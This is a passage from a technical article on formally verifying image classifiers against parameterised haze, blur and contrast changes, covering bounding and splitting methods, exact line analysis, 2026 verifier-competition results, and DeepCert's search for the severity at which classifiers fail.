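Some newer tools accept curved functions directly. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) uses linear relaxation-based perturbation analysis, whose software covers trigonometric functions and sigmoids (smooth S-shaped curves) as well as ReLU. These tools replace a curve with straight lines above and below it, which makes the result less precise. Removing the curve with a change of variable avoids that loss.

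The change of variable works only if it makes every pixel linear in the new variable, and no single change does this for haze when each pixel has its own distance. If t = 1 − ε is the share of a sign's own light that gets through, the sign's pixels are C + (x − C)t, but those of a background five times as far away are C + (x − C)t⁵. The background is nonlinear in t and the sign is nonlinear in t⁵, so the verifier must bound one of the two curves from above and below, preferably over short pieces of the range.

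### Blur, by fading between two kernels

Gaussian blur is also nonlinear in its parameter, the width σ. Brückner and Lomuscio avoid this by using kernels whose weights change linearly with a strength z. The weights go from those of the identity kernel, which has 1 in the centre and 0 elsewhere and leaves the image unchanged, to those of a chosen blur kernel.

Their example is the blur from a camera that moves diagonally during the exposure. The final 3×3 kernel has 1/3 in the centre, 1/3 in the top right corner and 1/3 in the bottom left. Each weight has the form az + b. The centre must be 1 at z = 0 and 1/3 at z = 1, so b = 1 and a = −2/3. The two corners must go from 0 to 1/3, so b = 0 and a = 1/3. The other six weights stay at 0. The kernel at strength z is therefore

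```
 0      0       z/3
 0    1−2z/3    0
z/3     0       0
```

The weights add up to 1 at every strength, so the blur doesn't brighten or darken the picture overall.

Blurring with a given kernel is a linear operation, so the blurred picture is also linear in z. The original photograph is the layer's bias. The weights come from applying the kernel of a-values to the photograph, which standard machine-learning software does in one step. If D is the fully blurred copy, the result simplifies to

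x' = x + z(D − x)

This is the haze formula with a blurred copy in place of the fog colour.

At strength z = 0.5, the picture is an even mixture of the sharp photograph and the fully blurred one, whereas a camera that moved half as far would produce a shorter streak. With a nine-pixel kernel, half strength puts 56% of the weight on the centre pixel and 6% on each of the other eight, but a five-pixel streak has 20% on each of its pixels. A proof for every strength of the nine-pixel kernel therefore doesn't cover a five-pixel streak.

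A chain of fades from one pixel to three, three to five, and so on up to nine can close this gap. For motion along a row, the chain reproduces the lengthening streak exactly if each pixel is treated as a small square of even colour. For example, a streak of four pixels puts weights of 1/4 on each of the three middle pixels and 1/8 on each end pixel, which are the weights of the fade from three to five pixels at z = 0.625. The chain takes four queries instead of one.

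Gaussian blur can use two inputs instead of a fade. In a 3×3 Gaussian kernel, the four side weights all equal e, the four corner weights all equal k, and the centre is 1 − 4e − 4k, so the blurred picture is linear in e and k. For every σ up to 1, e lies between 0 and 0.125 and k between 0 and 0.076. A proof over that rectangle would cover all these Gaussian blurs and some other blurs that no σ produces.

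Brückner and Lomuscio tested their method on several networks, the largest being ResNet18, with 11.7 million parameters. They took 50 CIFAR-10 pictures that the network classified correctly and allowed 30 minutes for each query. The verifier resolved every query, so the remaining pictures in each cell of the table are counterexamples.

| Kernel size | Maximum strength | Proved, box blur (all weights equal) | Proved, diagonal motion | Proved, sharpening |
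|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 32 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 10 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 40 of 50 |

Box blur of size 3 at strength 0.2 is very mild, since each pixel keeps 82% of its own value, but the network still fails on four of the 50 pictures. At size 9 and full strength it fails on 40, which isn't surprising because a 9-pixel square spans more than a quarter of the width of a 32-pixel picture. The network classifies all 50 pictures correctly when they are clear, so these counts aren't certified accuracy on the whole test set.

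The method can also compare different kinds of blur. On three small networks that read handwritten digits, Brückner and Lomuscio proved robustness in 36 of 45 cases for a nine-pixel streak along a row at full strength, but only 13 for a streak along the diagonal from top left to bottom right.

The darkest-to-brightest ranges that Mziou-Sallami and Adjed used in *Towards a Certification of Deep Image Classifiers against Convolutional Attacks* (2022) are exact for any single pixel, because a kernel with all its weight on the darkest neighbour produces the lower limit. Combining the ranges in a pixel box loses this exactness. If an image has a black line one pixel wide on a white background, every pixel in the line has a white neighbour, so the box allows them all to turn white at once and the line disappears. If two signs differ only in their digits, and the digits are drawn in strokes one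 pixel wide, both signs' boxes contain the same sign with no digits.

Mziou-Sallami and Adjed got modest results on 50 pictures of digits and 100 from CIFAR-10. When Brückner and Lomuscio reimplemented the method, it proved no picture robust on any of their networks at any kernel size. For ResNet18, the verifier found a counterexample in the box for all 50 pictures, including those proved robust with the fading kernels. However, a blur may not be able to produce these counterexamples.

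The pixel box's one advantage is that a successful proof would cover every kernel of the given size with weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, even if the kernel varied across the picture. Brückner and Lomuscio need a separate query for each kernel, and a proof for box blur doesn't cover diagonal motion blur.

### Several effects at once

Real photographs often show several effects at once, and some combinations are easy to attach to the network. Changing brightness and contrast together gives (1 + c)x + b before clipping, where c is the change in contrast and b the change in brightness. Each parameter multiplies only a fixed number, so the layer is still linear, with c and b as its two inputs. Kouvaros and Lomuscio checked this combination on a digit classifier with 1,481 neurons. For each of five ranges of the two parameters, their solver settled at least 97 of 100 queries within 200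 seconds each.

Problems arise when one effect acts on the output of another. Blur the picture with strength z, then add haze of severity ε:

x' = (1 − ε)(x + z(D − x)) + εC

Expanding this formula gives a term containing the product εz. The formula is linear in either variable when the other is fixed, but not when both vary, so a linear layer that takes both as inputs can't compute it. Haze followed by contrast has the same problem, because s multiplies a pixel value that already depends on ε.

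For these two pairs, another change of variable removes the product. For blur and haze, use w = (1 − ε)z as the second input in place of z:

x' = x + ε(C − x) + w(D − x)

This is linear in ε and w. If z may go up to q, then w may go up to q(1 − ε). A constraint solver can use that limit directly. A verifier that requires fixed limits must let w go up to q for every ε, which includes some pictures with more blur than q permits. With q = 0.4 and ε = 0.5, for example, w should stop at 0.2, but the fixed limit allows 0.4, equivalent to a blur of strength 0.8.

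For haze followed by contrast, the inputs are s and m = s(1 − ε), with m between (1 − p)s and s. Before clipping, the result is again linear:

x' = 0.5 + m(x − C) + s(C − 0.5)

Combining two blurs in different directions, with strengths z₁ and z₂, introduces the product z₁z₂, which no such substitution removes exactly. One can treat this product as a third input that ranges from 0 to the smaller of z₁ and z₂. These limits always hold because both strengths lie between 0 and 1. The resulting proof is sound, but it also covers some pictures that the two blurs can't produce, so it may fail where an exact method would succeed.

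Every extra input also multiplies the number of verifier runs needed when the range is cut into pieces. Ten pieces per input means 10 runs with one input and 10,000 with four. The wildfire team's second property concerns the sensor's blur function, whose four parameters all become inputs. With a limit of four hours per query, 1,251 of 2,011 queries ran out of time. Each query also includes a small neural network that imitates the sensor's blur, so the number of inputs is probably only part of the reason for the timeouts.

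## How a verifier settles the combined query

A haze layer reduces a question about thousands of pixel values to a question about one number, but the verifier must still answer it for every severity up to the bound. A very small composed network shows how this works. The picture is a single dark pixel of value 0.2, which white fog changes to v = 0.2 + 0.8ε. The classifier contains two ReLU functions, A = ReLU(v − 0.28) and B = ReLU(v − 0.36), and its margin is

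margin = 0.04 − A + 2B

A and B are both 0 until v reaches 0.28, so the margin stays at 0.04. Between 0.28 and 0.36 only A is positive, and the margin is 0.32 − v, which falls as the haze thickens. Above 0.36 both are positive, and the margin is v − 0.40, which rises. The margin is therefore negative exactly when ε lies between 0.15 and 0.25, and it is lowest at ε = 0.2, where it is −0.04. This network fails in light haze but recovers in thicker haze, so a tester who tried only ε = 0.5 would miss the failure.

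Two ReLUs are easy to work through by hand, but real classifiers have thousands or millions, so verifiers need methods that don't depend on drawing the curve.

### Interval bounds and linear bounds

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, carries a lower and an upper limit for each number through the network. For ε between 0 and 0.12, v lies between 0.2 and 0.296, so A lies between 0 and 0.016 and B is 0. The margin is at least 0.04 − 0.016 = 0.024, which proves robustness on this range with roughly as much computation as running the network twice.

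The same method fails on the range from 0.3 to 0.5, although the network is robust there. Now v lies between 0.44 and 0.6, A between 0.16 and 0.32, and B between 0.08 and 0.24. To be safe, the verifier must subtract the largest possible A and add the smallest possible B, which gives 0.04 − 0.32 + 2 × 0.08 = −0.12. But no severity produces both values, because A is 0.32 only when v is 0.6 and B is 0.08 only when v is 0.44.

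Linear bounds avoid this mistake by recording how each number depends on the input. A and B are both positive on this range, so A = v − 0.28 and B = v − 0.36. Substituting these expressions gives a margin of v − 0.40, which is at least 0.04, so the proof succeeds.

A ReLU that switches on or off within the range needs an approximation. If its input z runs from a negative limit l to a positive limit u, the straight line from 0 at z = l to u at z = u lies above the ReLU's graph. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies below it. On the full range from 0 to 0.5, where v runs from 0.2 to 0.6, both ReLUs switch. The verifier replaces A, which lowers the margin, by its upper line 0.8(v − 0.2), and B, which raises it, by the lower line α(v − 0.36):

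margin ≥ 0.04 − 0.8(v − 0.2) + 2α(v − 0.36)

With α = 0 or α = 1, the right-hand side falls to −0.28 at one end of the range. With α = 0.4, the terms in v cancel and the bound is −0.088 everywhere. This is much closer to the true minimum of −0.04, but the bound is still negative, so it leaves the query undecided.

The α in the name of the verifier α,β-CROWN refers to these adjustable slopes. Its developers write in the contest report by Ladner and colleagues that the program improves the slopes by gradient ascent on graphics processors, repeatedly adjusting them in whichever direction raises the bound.

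### Splitting the severity range

If the bounds on a range are too loose, the verifier can cut the range into pieces and bound each one separately. Cutting the range from 0 to 0.5 into five gives:

| Severity ε | Pixel value v | Margin on this piece | Lowest margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.20 to 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.04 | Proved |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.28 to 0.36 | 0.32 − v | −0.04 | Counterexample at ε = 0.2 |
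| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.36 to 0.44 | v − 0.40 | −0.04 | Counterexample at ε = 0.2 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.44 to 0.52 | v − 0.40 | 0.04 | Proved |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.52 to 0.60 | v − 0.40 | 0.12 | Proved |

A negative bound could come only from the approximation, so the verifier runs the network at ε = 0.2, where the bound is lowest. The actual margin there is −0.04, so 0.2 is a real counterexample, and a verifier would normally stop here.

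This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a lower bound for a piece and discards the piece if the bound is positive. If it isn't, the verifier looks for a counterexample, and if it finds none, it cuts the piece again. With enough cuts, even interval bounds can succeed where they failed before. For example, cutting the range from 0.3 to 0.5 into five pieces of width 0.04 gives a lower bound of 0.008 on the first piece and higher bounds on the others.

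Pieces must be narrower near the edge of the failing region. In this network, interval bounds succeed on a piece that starts above ε = 0.25 only if the piece is narrower than the distance from 0.25 to its starting point. A piece starting at ε = 0.251 must be narrower than 0.001. Queries therefore tend to take longest when the network is only just robust or only just fails.

### Following the line exactly

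For a single severity parameter, there is also an exact method. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) describes ExactLine, an algorithm that follows a straight line segment through a network and finds every point at which a ReLU switches.

Between two switches the network is linear, so the values at the two ends of a stretch determine the values in between. As ε goes from 0 to 0.5, the input of A rises from −0.08 to 0.32 and crosses zero a fifth of the way along, at ε = 0.1. The input of B rises from −0.16 to 0.24 and crosses zero two fifths of the way along, at ε = 0.2. In a deeper network, the algorithm would pass each of the three resulting stretches to the next layer, whose ReLUs might split them again.

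The margin is 0.04 at both 0 and 0.1, −0.04 at 0.2, and 0.20 at 0.5. Joining these points with straight lines shows the margin crosses zero at 0.15 and 0.25. The method therefore returns the whole failing range between them, whereas an ordinary verifier would return one counterexample.

The number of stretches could become large. Sotoudeh and Thakur show that it is at most on the order of d^l for a network with l ReLU layers of d units each. In practice, however, most ReLUs never switch along the segment, and the algorithm often finished within seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units, without a graphics processor.

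They also counted the linear pieces along the line from a completely black picture to each test picture for three CIFAR-10 classifiers. With some outliers excluded, the averages were about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100. The haze formula with C = 0 traces the same line, so these counts indicate how many linear pieces a full haze query might have on networks of that size.

Sampling can miss changes in a network's output. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, by varying the distance to an approaching aircraft. ExactLine found a stretch of "strong left" advice in a region where the network otherwise advised "weak left", but their plot of sampled distances did not show it.

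ExactLine requires an effect that moves the picture along a straight line or a few joined lines, and a network whose layers are all piecewise linear. Haze at one distance qualifies, as do Brückner and Lomuscio's fading kernels and contrast after the change of variable, since clipping is a pair of ReLUs. Haze with a different distance for each pixel does not qualify, because it moves the picture along a curve. Effects with two free parameters don't qualify either. For those queries, Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest using ExactLine to search some lines for counterexamples before starting a slower verifier.

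### Solving for the ReLUs

Constraint solvers such as Reluplex (Katz and colleagues) and its successor Marabou, which Paterson and colleagues used for haze, treat each ReLU as a choice between two cases. Either its input is at most 0 and its output is 0, or its input is at least 0 and its output equals its input. Once every choice is fixed, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which standard linear programming can solve quickly.

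In the small network, A and B can each be on or off, which gives four combinations. With both off, the margin is 0.04, so no counterexample exists. With A on and B off, the margin is 0.32 − v, which is zero or less for ε from 0.15 to 0.2. With both on, the margin is v − 0.40, which is zero or less for ε from 0.2 to 0.25. A cannot be off while B is on, because v would have to be both at most 0.28 and at least 0.36.

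Each added ReLU doubles the number of combinations, so 30 ReLUs have more than a billion. Reluplex therefore postpones the choices and first solves the linear part of the query, ignoring the link between each ReLU's input and output. For the small network, the solution might be ε = 0 and A = 0.04, which brings the margin down to 0. But at ε = 0 the input of A is −0.08, so A should be 0. Reluplex then adjusts the numbers to repair this ReLU and continues. It considers the two choices separately only when repairs to the same ReLU keep failing, which never happens for many ReLUs.

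α,β-CROWN also splits ReLUs into on and off, but it computes linear bounds for each case, which a graphics processor can do for many cases at once. Those bounds are useful only if they take account of the split. Suppose the verifier has set A on and B off, so that the margin is 0.32 − v. Over the full range of v, up to 0.6, this falls to −0.28. But B is off only when v − 0.36 is at most 0, so adding a multiple β of v − 0.36, with β at least 0, can only lower the margin. This gives a valid lower bound:

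margin ≥ 0.32 − v + β(v − 0.36)

At β = 1 the terms in v cancel and the bound is −0.04, which equals the lowest margin in this case. The program adjusts the β values the same way it adjusts the slopes.

The verifier's developers added a way to discard part of a piece, which they describe in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. On the piece from 0.2 to 0.3, for example, the bound v − 0.40 shows that only severities up to 0.25 can fail, so the verifier can drop the rest before cutting again. The developers reported that this reduced the running time by over 50% on one problem about the stability of a neural controller.

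### Splitting the input or the neurons

For haze or any other effect with a single severity parameter, splitting the input range is usually better than splitting on neurons. Halving the severity range halves the width of everything that depends on it, and many ReLUs stop switching within each half. A neuron split directly settles only one ReLU.

Each additional parameter that is split multiplies the number of pieces. Halving the range of each of the bias field's 32 coefficients once gives about 4.3 billion pieces. A good verifier starts with the parameter that matters most and does not have to split all of them, but this only delays the growth.

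Having few inputs also limits how many on-off combinations can occur. The 2024 paper *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* uses a classical result on how many regions a set of flat cuts can make. One layer of 1,000 ReLUs has at most 1,001 combinations with one input, about 500,000 with two, and about 42 billion with four. Even four inputs can therefore be too many for a method that examines every region, but a verifier can usually use bounds to settle large groups of regions together.

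When the inputs are individual pixels, the verifier generally has to split neurons. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on smaller networks and problems and splits ReLUs on larger networks. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, splits both at once.

### How hard the general problem is

Katz and colleagues proved that finding a counterexample is NP-complete, so a method that did this quickly for every network would also solve every other problem in NP quickly. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired flaws in the original proof and traced the difficulty to the number of ReLUs. The problem remains NP-complete even when the weights and constants take only three values.

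Proving that no counterexample exists is coNP-hard, even for networks with two layers. Every failure has a short certificate that is easy to check, but nobody knows how to provide one for every query that has no counterexample.

Nobody has proved that verification needs exponential time. The usual argument relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete logic problem, needs time exponential in its number of variables. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the new algorithm doesn't speed up all NP problems. Translating another problem into 3-SAT can add so many variables that the gain disappears, so the refutation does not by itself make verifiers faster.

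The failure of the hypothesis removes the support for one claim about composed models. A simple verification method lists all the linear regions of a network. For a network with ℓ layers, d inputs and n ReLUs, its running time grows roughly as n to the power (ℓ − 1)d. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) showed that this is essentially the best possible if the hypothesis holds. Since it doesn't, a much faster method may exist, though Fortnow points out that results derived from a false assumption aren't necessarily false.

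Froese and colleagues also show, without relying on the hypothesis, that the problem stays NP-hard for a fixed number of inputs if the network may be arbitrarily deep. A composed model with few parameters may therefore still be hard to verify.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

The yearly verifier contest is the best comparison of current tools. In July 2026 its main track had 3,373 queries in 24 benchmarks (sets of related queries), and the organisers ran each tool on rented computers that cost the same. The table lists all thirteen tools in order of their final score.

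| Place | Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total solved | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 878 | 898 | 1,776 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | 2,048 | 0 |
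| 8 | n2v | 632 | 1,045 | 1,677 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 799 | 759 | 1,558 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 683 | 695 | 1,378 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 559 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 254 | 0 | 254 | 955 |

The ranking doesn't exactly follow the totals because every benchmark has the same weight, whatever its size. α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the queries, but that figure depends on which benchmarks are included. The participants vote on which ones enter the main track, and almost a third of the queries come from one sentence-classification benchmark. On 60 queries chosen to cover a wide range of difficulty, from networks trained to be easier to verify, the same tool solved 38.

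Vibecheck, which came second, is largely the work of the AI coding agent Claude Code. It was built in two months by Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, who is also one of the contest's organisers. The tool combines most of the methods described above and gave no incorrect results, though several tools developed over years did.

SuperSimple is a useful baseline because its developer deliberately limited it to searching for counterexamples and then computing linear bounds with adjustable slopes, without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Splitting and tighter bounds therefore matter mostly for proofs, though SuperSimple also scored nothing on several benchmarks.

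### Wrong answers

The column of incorrect results counts two kinds of error together. A tool may report a proof when a counterexample exists, which could put a false claim into a safety case. It may also report a counterexample that is missing or fails the organisers' check, which is much less serious.

The sentence benchmark accounted for 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 errors and 54 of nnenum's 58. The only error by α,β-CROWN came from SoundnessBench, which contains planted counterexamples that standard searches miss. Of that benchmark's 60 queries, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 45, Vibecheck to 39 and PyRAT to 7, while CORA and SuperSimple found none.

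Some wrong proofs may have gone unnoticed. ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries on vision transformers, a type of image network that is hard to verify, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The contest recorded no errors on this benchmark, but the benchmark's designers had removed the pictures for which a search found a counterexample, and they warn that the remaining set may not expose unsound tools. Since ACT had ten incorrect results elsewhere, another verifier should confirm its 200 proofs before anyone relies on them.

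For 2026 the organisers also made the check on counterexamples stricter. Earlier contests allowed a small tolerance on the query's constraints, so a counterexample slightly outside them could be accepted. Suppose the small network's bound is p = 0.1499. The network is robust up to that bound, with a lowest margin of 0.00008, but a tolerance of 0.001 on ε would let a tool return ε = 0.1501, where the network fails. One tool could then receive points for a proof and another for a counterexample to the same query.

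Under the new rules, the input must lie exactly within the stated set, and the organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of the software. They still allow an error of 0.0001 in the network's output, because different programs round differently. So a tool that returns ε = 0.1499 would receive full points, but the organisers could not use its answer to penalise a tool that proved the property.

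A verdict that the property holds is harder to check than a counterexample because most tools output no proof with it. The organisers eventually want to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, running a second verifier built on different code is a sensible precaution.

### Writing the query down

The contest also introduced version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, the standard file format for queries. The older version had no formal grammar, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools differed slightly in what they accepted. That version was also cumbersome. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a robustness query for a network with 792 inputs that takes about two thousand lines in that format but one line in mathematical notation.

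The old format also forced people to build parts of the query into the network. One benchmark, on steering a taxiing aircraft, compares the network's output with a formula in its inputs. The format couldn't express this, so the designers added layers that copy the inputs to the output. Version 2.0 allows linear and nonlinear arithmetic and more than one network in the same query. A team could therefore write the haze formula as equations next to an unmodified classifier, as Paterson and colleagues did with their extended Marabou, and run other verifiers on the same file. All 24 benchmarks in the main track had a version in the new format, but tools still used the old one when they encountered something they couldn't parse.

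### Results on composed networks

Three benchmarks are especially relevant because they concern changes in a picture with a few underlying causes. The dist_shift benchmark joins a digit classifier to a network that generates slanted digits. The cgan benchmark joins a generator of road pictures to a network that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. The metaroom benchmark tests classifiers of indoor scenes under tiny camera movements. Each cell gives the number of proofs plus counterexamples, with the number of incorrect results in brackets. A dash means the contest report lists no result.

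| Tool | dist_shift (72 queries) | metaroom (100 queries) | cgan (21 queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 64 + 8 | 93 + 6 | 8 + 12 |
| Vibecheck | 64 + 8 | 93 + 6 | 8 + 12 |
| PyRAT | 64 + 8 | 93 + 5 | 8 + 11 |
| NeuralSAT | 64 + 8 | 92 + 6 | 4 + 12 |
| NNV | 49 + 8 | 92 + 4 | 0 + 11 |
| CORA | 64 + 8 | 90 + 0 | 0 + 7 |
| Bright | – | 93 + 6 | – |
| n2v | 64 + 8 | 91 + 5 | 0 + 6 |
| SuperSimple | 53 + 8 | – | – |
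| ACT | 64 + 1 (7) | – | – |
| nnenum | – | 50 + 2 | 0 + 1 |
| SobolBox | 0 + 8 | 0 + 4 | 9 + 10 (2) |
| Agate | 0 + 0 (8) | 0 + 0 (4) | 0 + 0 (18) |

Six tools solved every dist_shift query, and SuperSimple proved 53 of the 64 provable ones without any splitting, so this benchmark no longer distinguishes between the better tools. The metaroom results look just as good but are little evidence of robustness to real camera movement, because the queries cover movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. The queries also give each pixel its own separate range, which loses the information that a single movement caused all the changes.

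Only four tools proved any of the 21 cgan queries by a sound method, and neither of the two leading tools solved them all, even though the queries have only five inputs. The networks are large, with up to 68 million parameters, and some contain transformer layers. For comparison, nine tools solved all 60 queries on the taxiing controller, which has four inputs and about 200,000 parameters. Having few inputs evidently helps less when the generator and the network behind it are large.

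Unlike the other tools, SobolBox runs the network at many well-spread inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and reports "robust" if it finds no failure. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. On cgan it answered all 21 queries, more than any other tool, and got two wrong.

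## Testing and proof together: finding the severity at which a classifier fails

The queries so far check whether a classifier withstands haze up to a bound chosen in advance. An engineer comparing several classifiers may instead want to know how much haze each one can withstand. For each image, DeepCert searches for the severity at which a classifier starts to fail. It can check a severity by running the classifier or by using a verifier to seek a proof, and the two methods can give very different results.

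### DeepCert's search

DeepCert tests each classifier on each labelled picture separately. If the classifier labels the clear picture correctly, DeepCert searches for the failure severity between 0 and 1 by repeatedly halving that interval. At each step it applies the haze, contrast change or blur at the midpoint severity. The midpoint becomes the lower end of the interval if the classifier is still correct, and the upper end if it is not. Paterson and colleagues stopped once the interval was no wider than 0.002, which takes nine halvings.

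DeepCert can check the midpoint severity in two ways. Test-based verification runs the classifier once, on the picture at that severity, which proves nothing about lower severities. Formal verification uses the verifier Marabou to check whether any severity from 0 to the midpoint makes the classifier fail. This takes far more computation. DeepCert's published code, Contextual Robustness' *Source code for contextual_robustness.formal*, sends Marabou a separate query for each wrong class. With seven kinds of speed sign, one picture can therefore take 54 queries, six at each of nine midpoints.

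DeepCert uses the failure severities to plot how each classifier's accuracy falls as severity rises, overall and for each class. It also produces a counterexample for each picture, at a severity just past the point of failure. An engineer can look at these counterexamples and judge whether the system will ever encounter haze that thick.

### The best classifier depends on the weather

The main experiment used 32 by 32 pixel colour pictures of German speed signs showing seven limits from 30 to 120 km/h. The test set had 4,110 pictures. Paterson and colleagues trained six classifiers. Models 1A and 1B are small ReLU networks, with accuracies of 81.6% and 84.7% on clear pictures. Models 2A and 2B are larger ReLU networks, with accuracies of 86.8% and 86.6%. Models 3A and 3B are convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights across the picture, and reach 98.8% and 98.4%.

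On clear pictures, model 3A classifies about 16 more of the 4,110 signs correctly than 3B. In test-based verification it stays ahead until the haze severity reaches about 0.7, which means a visibility of about 50 m for a sign 20 m away. Beyond that, 3B is better, as it is under contrast changes. The ranking of the larger ReLU networks also changes. Model 2A has the highest clear accuracy of the four ReLU-only models, but others are more accurate in even a little haze. Model 2B performs fairly well in haze but badly under contrast changes.

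The overall curves do not show differences between signs. Model 3B is more robust to haze on 30 km/h signs, and 3A to haze on 70 km/h signs. In light haze, 3B misclassifies several 70 km/h signs that 3A classifies correctly. An engineer who chose 3B for its performance in thick fog would accept those errors in mild conditions, which a car meets far more often.

The "50 km/h" class looks almost immune to haze because both convolutional networks give that label to the single flat colour that remains at ε = 1. Signs in this class therefore still count as correctly classified when nothing is visible. They make up 18% of the test set, so a classifier that always answered "50 km/h" would score 18%. Accuracy near ε = 1 reflects this default answer, so it is not a useful basis for comparing models.

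Paterson and colleagues suggest that a car with a haze sensor could switch between classifiers as the haze thickens. The car would also need an estimate of the distance to the sign.

On CIFAR-10, the two convolutional networks get 84% and 85% of clear pictures right and outperform the simpler networks under most conditions. But when the blur severity exceeds 0.7, they do worse than networks that get only about half of the clear pictures right.

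### Haze and the pixel box rank models differently

Paterson and colleagues also used Marabou to find the failure severity for haze and the failure radius for a pixel box, on 30 pictures of 70 km/h signs. They printed the results for six of them:

| Picture | Box radius at failure, 1A | Box radius at failure, 1B | Haze at failure, 1A | Haze at failure, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
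| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.752 |
| 52 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.830 | 0.654 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.764 | 0.713 |
| 15 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.760 | 0.810 |

For pictures 4 and 52, 1B is more robust to pixel-box changes, but 1A is more robust to haze. (These results come from the paper's table; its text reverses them for picture 52.) For picture 114, the box radii are equal, but 1A withstands twice as much haze. If the sign is 20 m away, 1A fails when visibility drops to about 100 m and 1B at about 235 m.

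The ties are weaker evidence than the reversals. By default, DeepCert's search is precise only to within 0.002, so these box radii are between one and five steps from zero, and two models with the same figure may still differ slightly. Six selected pictures can't show how often the two measures disagree, but they do show that a pixel-box result is an unreliable guide to which of two classifiers will recognize a given sign in fog.

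### Where testing and proof disagree

For all 30 sign pictures, testing and proof gave the same failure severity. On CIFAR-10, Paterson and colleagues again checked 30 pictures and found an exception, picture 14, a truck. The small network 4A labels it as follows:

| Haze severity | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0.002 to 0.050 | Truck |
| 0.0723 to 0.15 | Automobile |
| 0.18 and 0.2 | Truck |
| 0.365 | Bird |

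Testing put the classifier's failure at a haze severity of 0.365, while proof put it at 0.0723. For an object 20 m away, these severities correspond to visibilities of about 130 m and about 800 m, and the latter barely counts as fog. The classifier fails in light haze, recovers as the haze thickens, and then fails again.

The test's result lies between 0.25 and 0.5, so the classifier must have been wrong at severity 0.5 and right at 0.25. The test then tried no severity below 0.25, so it missed the first failure.

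### Why halving needs a single switch

If the classifier is correct at the midpoint, the search discards every severity below it. This is safe only if the classifier, once wrong, stays wrong as severity increases. The small example network from the previous section does not, since it fails only for severities from 0.15 to 0.25. The table shows some of the nine search steps on that network with each kind of check.

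| Step | Severity tested | Result | Range submitted for proof | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Correct | 0 to 0.5 | Counterexample |
| 2 | 0.75 | Correct | 0 to 0.25 | Counterexample |
| 3 | 0.875 | Correct | 0 to 0.125 | Proved |
| 4 | 0.938 | Correct | 0 to 0.188 | Counterexample |
| 5 | 0.969 | Correct | 0 to 0.156 | Counterexample |
| 9 | 0.998 | Correct | 0 to 0.1504 | Counterexample |

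Testing climbs towards 1 and never finds a failure. Proof ends with the failure severity between 0.1484 and 0.1504.

Binary search works with proofs because each query covers every severity from 0 up to some limit. If one range contains a failure, every larger range contains it too, so the answer can change only once as the limit rises. Elboher and colleagues used this to check Airbus's runway classifier at nine strengths of contrast change. They could deduce 62% of the answers for 1,145 pictures, so they ran the verifier only 3,915 times.

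The idea extends to two effects at once, brightness and pixel noise, on a grid of strengths. In each row and column of the grid, the answer changes from "proved" to "counterexample" at most once, so the boundary between the two is a staircase. Following this boundary took 59% fewer queries than filling in the grid.

A classifier's answer often changes more than once as an effect gets stronger. Pei and colleagues plotted which settings made MobileNet, a widely used image classifier, change its answer. For one photograph, every blur size above 6 pixels changed the answer, which is the pattern that halving needs. For one photograph under brightness changes, they found no obvious pattern. The same problem affects tests that use only the strongest version of an effect. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, studied small networks that steer a simulated car in fog,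 at night and in low sun. One network passed when they checked only the conditions they had simulated, even though its steering was worst at an intermediate strength.

Testing many evenly spaced severities improves on halving and takes little compute. With 500 severities, the gaps are 0.002 wide, so the test catches any failing stretch wider than that. Testing all 4,110 signs would need about two million runs of the classifier, which would take about six minutes at the 0.17 milliseconds per picture that Pei and colleagues measured for a steering network on a laptop. The test proves nothing about severities within the gaps, though sampling can support a statistical claim about them, as the next section explains.

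### The limits of DeepCert's proofs

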